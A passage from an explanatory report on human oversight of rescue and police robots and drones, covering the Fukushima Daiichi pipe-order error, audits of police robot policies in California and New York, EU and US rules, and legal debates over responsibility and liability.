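Regular use can also strengthen the wrong habits. Fire and police squads, which presumably fly more often than the others, made 44 of the 51 errors at Hurricane Ian. The eight fire and police squads averaged 5.5 errors each, while the two university and insurance squads averaged 3.5. The difference is small, and the fire and police squads may have flown more missions, but it fits the idea that they were reverting to their usual procedures. They probably also need, therefore, to practise working under another agency's rules.

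Standard tests could show when a skill is fading. Suppose an operator drives a robot through the same staircase test every month and usually finishes in four minutes. If they take six minutes one month, they should practise before the next call.

Murphy also suggests setting aside an area where operators can practise just before a mission. Ten minutes of practice could be too long if someone is trapped in smoke, but if firefighters first have to shore up a wall, the operator can practise without delaying anyone.

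### The pipes at Fukushima Daiichi

Crews can practise a difficult task thoroughly and still make mistakes preparing for it. On 22 August 2024, the Tokyo Electric Power Company was about to use a robot to collect a fragment of melted fuel from the Unit 2 reactor at its wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Workers push the robot in with five pipes, each 1.5 metres long, and operators then control it from a safer place, the Times Colonist reports. During a final check, the team at the reactor noticed that the first pipe was the wrong one and stopped work.

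As TEPCO explains in *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024), the mistake began on 27 July. A contractor's workers had to carry the five pipes to a passage near the robot, but their radiation exposure was approaching the amount planned for the day. They carried four and left pipe 1 behind. In their hurry to leave, they wrongly assumed that they had moved all five and told the main contractor's work manager that they had. Because of the radiation, the manager did not go to check.

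The next day, the manager told the workers to thread a cable through the pipes. They found only four, assumed that pipe 1 was already attached to the robot, and threaded the cable through pipes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The manager inspected the work, noticed that a pipe was missing and found it, but took it for pipe 2 without reading its number. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 have the same design, so their order does not matter. The manager therefore had the workers put the missing pipe just before pipe 5, partly to limit their exposure to radiation. This would have made sense for pipe 2, but the missing pipe was pipe 1, which has a different design. The final order was 2, 3, 4, 1, 5.

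Pipe 1 looks like the others from outside, and workers in full-face masks could not always read the markings. Operators in the remote control room could not see the numbers.

| Who checked | What they checked | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's workers, 27 July | Nothing before leaving | That they had moved all five pipes |
| Main contractor's manager, 27 July | The workers' report | That the report was right |
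| Main contractor's manager, 28 July | How many pipes had a cable | That the missing pipe was number 2 |
| TEPCO, after the cable work | That the cable was in place | That the pipes were in the same order as in training |
| Team at the reactor, 22 August | The first pipe itself | Nothing that hid the error |

Asia Business Daily, citing the Japanese broadcaster NHK, reports that neither TEPCO nor the main contractor checked the site during the month between installation and the planned start.

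Extra checks help much less when each person relies on the previous person's check. If three people each miss one error in ten and check separately, all three will miss only about one error in 1,000. If the second and third people only read the first person's report, the group will still miss about one in ten. At Fukushima, reading the number on one pipe would have helped more than adding another signature.

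Training had encouraged TEPCO's assumption. Workers had practised threading the cable at a mock-up where the pipes were already in the right order, so they never had to check the numbers. They had not practised moving the pipes, because the contractor regarded this as general preparation. TEPCO was concentrating on nuclear and worker safety and had put neither the transport nor the cable work on its list of tasks to check, and it names this as the main cause. The valve rehearsal at the German chemical plant had also left out the approach.

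TEPCO then marked the pipes, wrote their order into the procedure and recruited people experienced in difficult site work to review the whole process. It also decided to check such work directly and to stop whenever it could not confirm that a task had gone to plan. It restarted the retrieval on 10 September, 19 days after the halt, according to TEPCO's *Commencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024).

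A week later, pictures from the robot's cameras stopped reaching the control room properly. TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) describes how the crew discovered this during a check before trying to pick up any fuel. Work resumed on 28 October with TEPCO staff watching in the control room, according to TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024). The new checks could not prevent an equipment fault, but without the camera check, the crew might have discovered this one while the robot was holding radioactive debris.

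### Checks that find mistakes

A checker needs to look at the pipe or photograph itself. Peres and Murphy want drone squads to check their data after every flight, and the observer could do this so that the pilot isn't checking their own work. If opening a few pictures takes five minutes, checking all 34 Ian missions would have taken less than three hours. These checks would probably have exposed all four failures while the squads could still fly again, because three sets of photographs showed the wrong view and the fourth squad had no recording.

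People can also start signing for checks they haven't done. A service can test for this by planting a mistake in an exercise, such as a blank memory card or a pipe with the wrong number, and seeing whether the checker notices.

Planners have to leave time for the check. At Fukushima, the workers left without counting the pipes because they were close to the day's planned radiation dose. If the planners had allowed for a minute of counting within that dose, the workers would have had less reason to skip it.

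#### Freedom to stop

The team at Fukushima stopped about an hour after it began inserting the robot, even though this publicly delayed a mission that the company had prepared for months. The team could not correct the pipes that day without exceeding the workers' radiation limits.

Peres and Murphy recommend that a drone's safety officer or observer be free to step in, and preferably be a trained pilot who can recognise trouble. Stepping in may be harder in a squad whose members criticise each other, because an unsure observer may prefer to say nothing.

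Some people will report a mistake only in confidence. CHIRP's *Aviation Feedback* (2025), from a British confidential reporting scheme that covers drones, includes items on software, fatigue and stress. The pilots at Ian, who disliked questions at the end of a long day, might have told such a scheme more a week later. Their reports would come too late to help the mission, but they could give investigators reasons they can't get from a log.

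#### Rehearsing with commanders

Commanders, like operators, need to practise. The US Army's chemical-defence school at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, began adding robots to its courses for captains and senior sergeants in 2025. In February 2026, students there watched live video from a robot moving through another part of the building and sketched the hazards it found, according to DVIDS's *Robotic systems transform CDTF training, enhance capabilities* (2026).

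The school has not reported whether its graduates make better decisions, but a commander who has tried to draw a room from a robot's video probably better understands how much the camera misses. The exercise would be even more useful if the instructors cut the video halfway through, so that the commander had to decide whether to wait, send people in or bring the robot back.

#### Reviews that change the next mission

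During the Hurricane Ian response, Murphy and Manzini corrected the file names themselves each evening. This got the pictures to commanders sooner, but it may have left some squads unaware of their mistakes. Murphy and colleagues suggest using the logs during a deployment. If a squad's errors increased, the task force leader could find out why within the same shift, and then retrain the squad or let it rest.

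The squads had already received training, a briefing and a slip of paper, so another reminder would probably not have helped. Murphy and colleagues argue that software to help crews set up missions and package their data may be more useful than making drones better at flying themselves. If the crew selected a mission before take-off and the software put the mission's name on every file, the squads could no longer make the most common mistake from the Hurricane Ian response. The task force leader could check the next day's log to see whether this had worked.

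## Laws and public bodies that set limits and check use

A task force leader can correct a careless drone squad within a day, but if a police force or fire department ignores its own rules, someone outside the agency has to notice and act. Legislatures, councils and regulators can approve a robot's purchase, limit its uses, make the agency name who is responsible, require a record of each mission, send auditors and, as a last resort, withdraw the robot. The later controls depend on the earlier ones. For example, auditors can't tell whether a robot entered a home without permission if nobody recorded where it went.

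California and New York City have put several of these controls into law for their police. In California, elected officials vote on the equipment, while New York City mainly requires the police to publish their policies.

### California's yearly vote

San Francisco debated robots armed with explosives in 2022 under California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* covers "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles" and other military-style equipment. According to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*, a police department must post a draft policy 30 days before a public hearing, and its council must approve the policy before the department buys or uses new equipment. Each year the department publishes a report, holds a community meeting and asks elected officials to approve the policy again, according to the American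 Friends Service Committee's *California AB 481* (2024).

The officials must consider whether a reasonable alternative would be as safe, whether the policy protects people's rights, and whether past use followed it. If one type of equipment fails this test, they must either refuse to renew its authorisation or require changes to the policy. For example, if a department reports nine missions by its robot dog but gives a reason for only six, the council can ask about the other three. If it gets no answer, it can withdraw the robot dog and leave the drones in service.

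AB 481 covers police, sheriffs, prosecutors and probation departments, but not fire services, so a council doesn't have to vote under it on a firefighting robot like the 1.6-tonne RS3 in Los Angeles, even though the robot could crush someone. State agencies such as the highway patrol need a policy, but not an annual report or a governing body's approval, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2024-DLE-13* (2024). The words "remotely piloted" in the law's definition may also leave a gap, because a department could argue that nobody pilots a robot that navigates by itself. Lawmakers could prevent that argument by adding autonomous vehicles to the definition.

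#### Missing reports

Many departments do not follow the law. For *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments had posted a policy and every annual report since 2022. A footnote lists nine sheriffs, probably because it includes Kern and Monterey, which also appear in a list of agencies with no report for 2022.

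Agencies that post every report may still post poor ones. Carlsbad's police are among the 16, but Lindsay-Poland and Tu say that their report only lists equipment and doesn't describe how officers used it. Santa Ana's police are also among the 16, but a commander told about ten people at a community meeting that the department had been out of compliance for two years, according to LAist's *Santa Ana police have been violating state military equipment law*.

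In a third example, the Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the city's police failed to track equipment properly or to explain when, why and how they used it. According to the Davis Vanguard, the next annual report also fell short, and the controller urged the council to reject the department's next equipment policy. The department does describe individual missions in a separate yearly report on its robot dog, which it uses a few times a year.

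Lindsay-Poland and Tu work for an advocacy group. They looked only at websites, so they may have missed reports that police gave to a council but never posted. Some departments also delete old reports when they post new ones, which still prevents residents from comparing one year with the next.

AB 481's approval requirement has had the law's clearest effect on robots. San Francisco's police had to ask publicly for permission to use robots armed with explosives, and the city reversed its approval after a backlash. There is much less evidence that annual reports have changed how police use robots, and officials may not have enough time to study them. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department’s Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) recommended a timetable that gives the council adequate time for review.

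### New York's published policies

New York City's 2020 Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police to publish a proposed policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner considers the comments before issuing the final policy. The city council receives a copy but does not vote on it. The Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption watchdog, audits the policies every year.

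The police department soon tested this law when it bought two robot dogs in 2023, with arms, thermal cameras, a gas sensor and a laser scanner that makes 3D maps. It published no new policy, because an existing one for "situational awareness cameras" already mentioned the simpler robot it had leased in 2021. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) describes what auditors found when they compared that policy with the police department's internal documents.

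The public policy allowed only the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, to authorise use of the robot dog. The page-and-a-half operators' guide left this out, so an operator could have followed the guide and broken the policy. The guide also banned weapons on the robot, but the public policy did not mention the ban. Residents therefore had less reassurance than the internal rules would have given them.

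The policy also claimed there were no known health and safety issues. Boston Dynamics' manuals warned of broken bones, amputated fingers and death, and advised against using the robot in homes. The police had used one inside a residential building in July 2023.

A later audit found a similar gap for drones. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), the published policy required one technical unit to operate and supervise every flight, but several other units were flying drones without it. The police department reportedly flew more than 4,000 missions in a year but gave auditors records from only its Transit Bureau, so they couldn't tell whether the flights followed the policy.

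The Brennan Center for Justice adds that the police failed to give auditors documents they had requested about security robots, and argues that police pressure has weakened the inspector general's office. By April 2026, the office reported that it had received everything it requested for its open investigations. Access may have improved, but an audit law still needs a way to force a department to hand over its records.

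#### What the audits changed

The police at first rejected almost all the advice in the 2022 audit. Their position had changed a great deal by April 2026, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026).

| Audit | Recommendations | Earlier response | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance policies, 2022 | 15 | 14 rejected | 6 implemented, 3 partly implemented, 2 accepted but not yet implemented, 1 under consideration, 3 rejected |
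| Robots and other new technologies, May 2024 | 7 | 2 rejected | 5 implemented, 1 rejected, 1 no longer relevant |
| Drones, December 2024 | 10 | All accepted | 7 implemented, 3 partly implemented |

The New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025) strengthened the existing law by requiring separate policies for technologies that differ in function, and gives cameras on autonomous robots as an example. The police must also look for physical hazards every year, including any in manufacturers' warnings. They had 270 days to update their policies and issued new ones in February 2026, close to the deadline.

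The Department of Investigation links most of the progress on its robot recommendations to this law. The audits probably helped mainly by showing the council what to require, since the police had resisted much of the same advice when following it was voluntary.

The new robot policy discloses more to the public, including that misuse could cause severe injury or death. It also lets a supervisor from a specialist unit approve use of the robot dog, which only the Chief of Department could do under the old policy. The change may be sensible, because a supervisor can decide faster and probably knows the robot better. But the police made it without a council vote, which shows that a disclosure law does little to limit them.

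They still reject a recommendation to add ways of monitoring whether officers follow each technology's policy. Auditors can see from the police log who approved a mission, but without video they cannot tell what the robot did after it entered.

### The Policing Project's framework

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on using robots to apply force. It also wants regulation to specify what police may use robots for, instead of leaving this to individual departments. For each mission, police would record the type of incident, how the robot served an approved purpose, what data it collected and how the incident ended. With such a record, a council could ask about the Los Angeles mission in which police got permission to search one flat but sent the robot into the one next door.

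A human operator would decide where the robot goes and how it interacts with people, while its software could steer around obstacles. The robot would automatically log the operator's commands. Auditors could then see that an operator sent it into a bedroom at 2:32 pm, even if the officers' written account mentioned only the hallway. The auditors would still need the video to judge whether the operator had a good reason.

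This rule is harder to apply to a robot that explores a building by itself. If a person chooses the building and the software chooses every room, the person has made only one decision about where the robot goes. The Policing Project asks for a "reasonable degree of control" and accepts that courts have probably not yet defined it. A council could be more specific by requiring a person to approve each home before the robot enters.

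State attorneys general, inspectors general or similar officials would audit the police, and independent testers would check that robots are safe near people. New York's experience suggests that auditors also need the power to demand records and a deadline for the police to respond.

The most unusual proposal would require manufacturers to be able to disable or take back a robot if police break the law or the terms of service. This could stop misuse even if a city was slow to act. But a manufacturer has a financial reason to avoid disabling a customer's robot, and a mistaken or hacked shutdown could leave a robot blocking a staircase during a rescue. New York's police also run their robots on a closed network, which a manufacturer may be unable to reach. A safer rule would have a court or auditor decide whether the police had broken the rules, and let the manufacturer disable the robot only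 between missions.

### What the EU requires of makers and users

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on the system's purpose.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or similar control that brings the system to a safe halt. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A search robot that showed "no victims" without indicating that smoke had blocked its camera's view would probably fail these requirements.

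Article 26 covers the user, which the Act calls the deployer. A fire service with a high-risk robot would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The service would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it seemed dangerous, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. They don't set a maximum number of robots per person or a maximum shift length, so a service would have to decide for itself what "support" means for an overseer working at night.

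#### Which robots the Act reaches

A robot can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. Under the text that the EU adopted in 2024, the main cases look like this:

| System | Position under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| A bomb-disposal robot that a person steers directly, with no AI | Outside the Act |
| A ground robot whose AI keeps it from hitting people | High-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it |
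| Software that decides which emergency gets a drone first | High-risk |
| A police robot that identifies faces at a distance | High-risk, and police may use it live in public only for narrow purposes, such as finding an abducted person |
| A robot used only for military purposes | Exempt |

An ordinary search robot that navigates rubble on its own does not become high-risk under the EU AI Act just because lives depend on it. For drones covered by EU aviation law, the Act leaves most requirements to that law.

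The EU has since amended the AI Act. The new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and clarifies the Act's scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Manufacturers of ground robots therefore need to check whether the amended Act still applies directly to their machines or machinery law covers them instead.

The amendments also postponed both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A service that buys a high-risk robot in December 2026 could use it for about a year before either article applied, or about 20 months if the AI is built into a regulated product. The service could still ask for the same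 features in the purchase contract.

#### Supervising a machine that drives itself

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply sooner, from 20 January 2027, and is more specific about self-driving machines. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangers that need their attention.

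A machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This rule makes sense in a warehouse, where a robot that has lost its supervisor can wait, but it would be a serious problem for search robots meant to explore beyond radio range and report when they return. On a plain reading, such a robot would have to stop as soon as it lost contact, perhaps in the only passage to a survivor. Smoke could also cause trouble, since it might block the supervisor's view of where the robot was working.

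A manufacturer could offer a separate mode for rescues, but it would still have to show that the mode met the regulation's safety requirements. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for the military or the police but has no similar exclusion for fire services, so a robot designed for firefighters could face different rules from an almost identical one designed for police. Regulators could help by publishing guidance on how a rescue robot can lose contact and still comply.

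The regulation also requires a machine to record data about its safety decisions if its safety functions rely on software that learns. That data must remain available for a year, and it would provide part of the "black box" that Murphy and Woods wanted.

### From one pilot to a responsible organisation

US aviation law has traditionally made one person answerable for each flight. Under Part 107, the standard rules for small drones, that person is the remote pilot in command, who also has the final say over the flight. Without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the drone must stay within sight and one person may not fly two drones at once. Public agencies can also fly under a separate FAA authorisation.

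Requiring the pilot to keep the drone in sight works well when the pilot stands outside a burning building, but not when the drone takes off from a firehouse roof before anyone reaches the fire. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The organisation flying the drones would take over much of the pilot's responsibility. It would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of its flights, and flight coordinators to monitor the drones and step in when necessary. The proposal includes a category for police, firefighting and other public-interest work.

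*How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) reports that in July 2026, US standards on whether a drone crew is fit to fly still came mainly from Part 107. The FAA's final rule may differ from the proposal, so a service should check what the FAA has adopted before changing its procedures.

Moving responsibility to the organisation makes sense if one person watches many drones. Suppose a fire department assigns eight drones to one coordinator, and three need help at once in a storm. Whoever decided on eight should have to justify it, since the coordinator did not choose that number. But a coordinator and a supervisor may each expect the other to ground the drones, while a single pilot knows the final decision is theirs. A department can avoid this by letting the coordinator bring any drone home without asking permission.

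The EU's method for assessing the risk of drone flights includes objectives for the crew's training and working conditions. Ley and Carnaroli note that member states and operators still largely decide what counts as fit to fly. EU aviation law excludes police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights that a state controls, unless the state chooses to apply the law to them. National rules can therefore matter more to a European fire service than EU rules.

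### A military rule that divides the duties

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. It does not cover unarmed robots or civilian police, but it is a useful model because it gives each group its own duties. The department issued the first version in 2012 and a revised one in January 2023, which sets out these duties:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developers and testers | Design weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, test them under realistic conditions, and give operators a readable display and clear ways to switch functions on and off |
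| Senior officials | Review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them |
| Commanders | Authorise and direct their use with appropriate care, following the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Operators | Use them with the same care, after proper training |

A developer who supplies an unreadable display has failed in their own duty, even if a commander accepts the weapon and an operator has trained on it. Senior officials must also review the weapon twice, and at the second review they have test results that did not exist at the first. A fire service could similarly approve a robot's purpose before buying it and its actual performance before the first mission.

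The directive's main weakness is the word "appropriate". The directive does not define how much human judgement is enough or require a person to approve every target. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a system that intercepts incoming missiles has to react faster than one that attacks a building. But when something goes wrong, a developer and a commander could each argue that they had left enough room for human judgement. A rescue service could set a more precise rule, such as how quickly an operator must be able to stop the robot.

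### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Research suggests that people often cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice from a computer or override good advice. Green argues that requiring a human overseer can therefore make a flawed system look acceptable, and that the overseer may take the blame when the system fails.

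Green's argument fits some robots better than others. A teleoperated bomb robot does nothing until a person moves the controls, so the operator has some power over it. Someone watching six self-driving robots is much closer to the people Green describes. Even if a law required that person to be trained and authorised, three robots could still get into trouble at once.

In Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, Max Isaacs of the Policing Project responds to the worry that rules for police robots legitimise them. Isaacs says that without rules, police will use robots anyway, with few restrictions. This is a good reply where police already own the robots, as they do in many American cities. It is less convincing where police have not yet bought a robot, because the council can still refuse it.

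Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, so naming an overseer on a form is not enough. This is a higher standard than many policies set, but it helps only if someone tests whether the overseer can do the job. Otherwise, a provider could supply a stop button and a thorough manual for a system that always moves too fast for anyone to stop.

Green would keep oversight but require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and then get democratic approval. California's yearly vote resembles the last step. Most of the departments in the 2026 review had not posted all the required documents, which suggests that public bodies can neglect their duties much as individual overseers can. A vote is also a poor safeguard if officials know only what the police choose to tell them.

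A trial would give council members better evidence for their vote. Before a council lets one operator supervise six robots, the department could run an exercise in which two robots get stuck and a third approaches a person lying on the floor. If the operator does not stop the third robot in time, the council could approve fewer robots or none.

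## Who answers when a mission goes wrong

If an operator fails to stop a robot on a real mission, rather than in a trial the department can repeat, someone may die. The person blamed for the death may not be the one who deserves it, as MIT Technology Review points out in an article on automated systems.

### The person nearest the controls

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine's reputation. When an automated system fails, people blame the nearest person, who had little control over it, instead of the technology. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a moral crumple zone.

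In 1979, a jammed valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

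Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose went so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus had started replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

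Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. A rescue robot could pass a similar test by handing control to its operator halfway up a burning staircase, when it was too late for the operator to do much.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

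The operators in all three cases made mistakes, and a safety driver who looks away from the road has failed at the main part of the job. Elish objects to treating such mistakes as the whole explanation. She chose the cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person, and none involves a rescue robot.

She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not see the fault, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, when the manufacturer had already been blamed. A search robot's operator is in a worse position, because the press may get the video within hours, and once someone has circled the victim's arm in the footage, it is hard to believe that anyone could have missed it.

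### When nobody seems responsible

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that nobody will be responsible. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) about weapons that choose their own targets. If one committed a war crime, he argues, it would be unfair to blame a programmer or commander who could not control its choice, and pointless to punish the machine, so using such weapons would be wrong.

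One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. Rescue teams already send in dogs, and a handler who can't predict a dog's every move still answers for bringing it. But handlers have long experience of how dogs fail, while new software may fail in a way nobody has seen. If a victim detector stops learning before its release, though, the manufacturer can test that exact version on thousands of pictures, so the gap is probably smaller for today's search robots than for the machines Matthias had in mind.

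*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. People already die in earthquakes without anyone being to blame. If robots save many more people than they harm, a rare death for which no one is to blame may be acceptable. But someone should still have to explain the death, compensate the family and fix the fault. Otherwise, an agency could use the gap as an excuse.

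### Two tests of human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what people need to remain responsible for an autonomous system. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that such control requires more than a person who is present or able to press a button, and they propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

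The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that matter to those reasons. One example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Robin Murphy gives a robotic example on the website of her rescue-robotics centre, CRASAR. A researcher told the press that a robot could not harm people because it avoided them, but it was only avoiding sources of heat. Such a robot might steer around a radiator and drive into a victim whose cold, wet clothes hid their body heat.

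The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. That person need not be at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to react in time but is responsible for choosing to drink. Likewise, a fire chief who puts an exhausted operator on a night shift may be responsible for what the operator misses.

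Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check, before they start, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. Control can still fail if the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. For instance, programmers may know a system's limits but leave decisions about its use to commanders, who accept responsibility for those decisions but overestimate the system, so neither group meets the tracing condition.

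#### Objections to the tests

It is often unclear whose reasons a robot should follow. A trapped person wants the robot to stay, while the commander may need it elsewhere. A robot could also follow a bad commander's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say control is necessary for a system to be morally good but doesn't guarantee it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in this idea of control so designers can apply it more easily.

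The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet, since one person is enough. A service could train a single "responsible officer" and leave everyone else ignorant, which would make that officer a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that tracing is meant to ensure that people along the chain are able and willing to prevent harm. That is a good answer only if the officer has real power over the mission, because even an expert on the detector can't correct a bad report while off duty.

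Control is also difficult to measure, and asking operators after a mission whether they felt in control gives only weak evidence that they were. Zhang (2022), in the master's thesis *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, studied the feeling of control in a simulated search-and-rescue task where a robot responded to people's instructions after a delay. Explanations from the robot improved participants' situation awareness, especially their grasp of what would happen next, but had no significant effect on how much control they felt. Participants who often played computer games tended to feel more in control.

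### Negligence, employers and immunity

To win compensation for negligence, an injured person or their family usually has to prove that someone owed the injured person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a court will expect less of an operator in a burning building than of one in an office.

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a victim's family would normally sue the fire service rather than the operator. The service can also be at fault itself, for example if it trained the operator poorly. If a researcher on loan from a university is driving the robot, the court may first have to decide whether the university or the fire service was directing the work. Safety regulators can impose separate penalties. CRASAR mentions a Swedish company that was fined after its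 robot injured a worker.

Rescue services often have fewer legal duties to individuals than people expect. In England, a fire service that answers a call is generally liable only if it makes matters worse. Many US states treat the duty to rescue as owed to the public as a whole, unless the service has made a specific commitment to someone. In England, a false all-clear might count as making matters worse if it stopped neighbours from digging, because they might have saved the person if the service had never come.

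US state laws also give public bodies and their staff immunities, which often protect policy choices, such as whether to buy a robot, more than careless work. Some immunities are broader, such as California's, which generally shields public bodies and their employees from liability for injuries caused in fighting fires or by the condition of firefighting equipment. A court might have to decide whether that covers a search robot in a collapsed building.

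Claims that an official violated someone's constitutional rights follow different rules. Under qualified immunity, officials do not have to pay damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. This can help police who use force through a robot, because courts have decided few such cases. A city has no qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy, custom or serious failure to train caused the violation. Failing to find a trapped person will rarely violate the US Constitution. The Dallas grand jury's decision not to charge the officers did not settle whether anyone could sue, because criminal charges are separate from civil claims.

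### Product liability and the new EU rules

A family can also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. They usually have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In the US, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that point by covering software, whether or not it comes inside a machine. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A robot that a fire service bought in November 2026 stays under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones.

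A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and, if its very purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. Boston Dynamics prohibits "life-critical" uses of Spot, and a court could take that instruction into account. But a manufacturer that sells robots to rescue teams will struggle to argue that it could not foresee their use in rescues.

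The directive also offers some protection against the moral crumple zone. If a defect and another person's mistake, such as the operator's, together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the fire service afterwards.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a fire service cannot claim for a wrecked robot. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, though Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that a company that builds it into a commercial product may still be liable. It is less clear whether the rules cover a university that builds a robot for its own use. The directive counts the university as a manufacturer, but it covers an unsold robot only if the robot is first used in a commercial activity, and a free rescue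 mission may not qualify.

#### National laws

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, and 13 countries, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. Germany also belongs on the finished list, since it published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

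If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private manufacturer. The courts will apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland does not plan to allow that defence, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore be liable there for a detector that fails in a way its developers had no means of finding.

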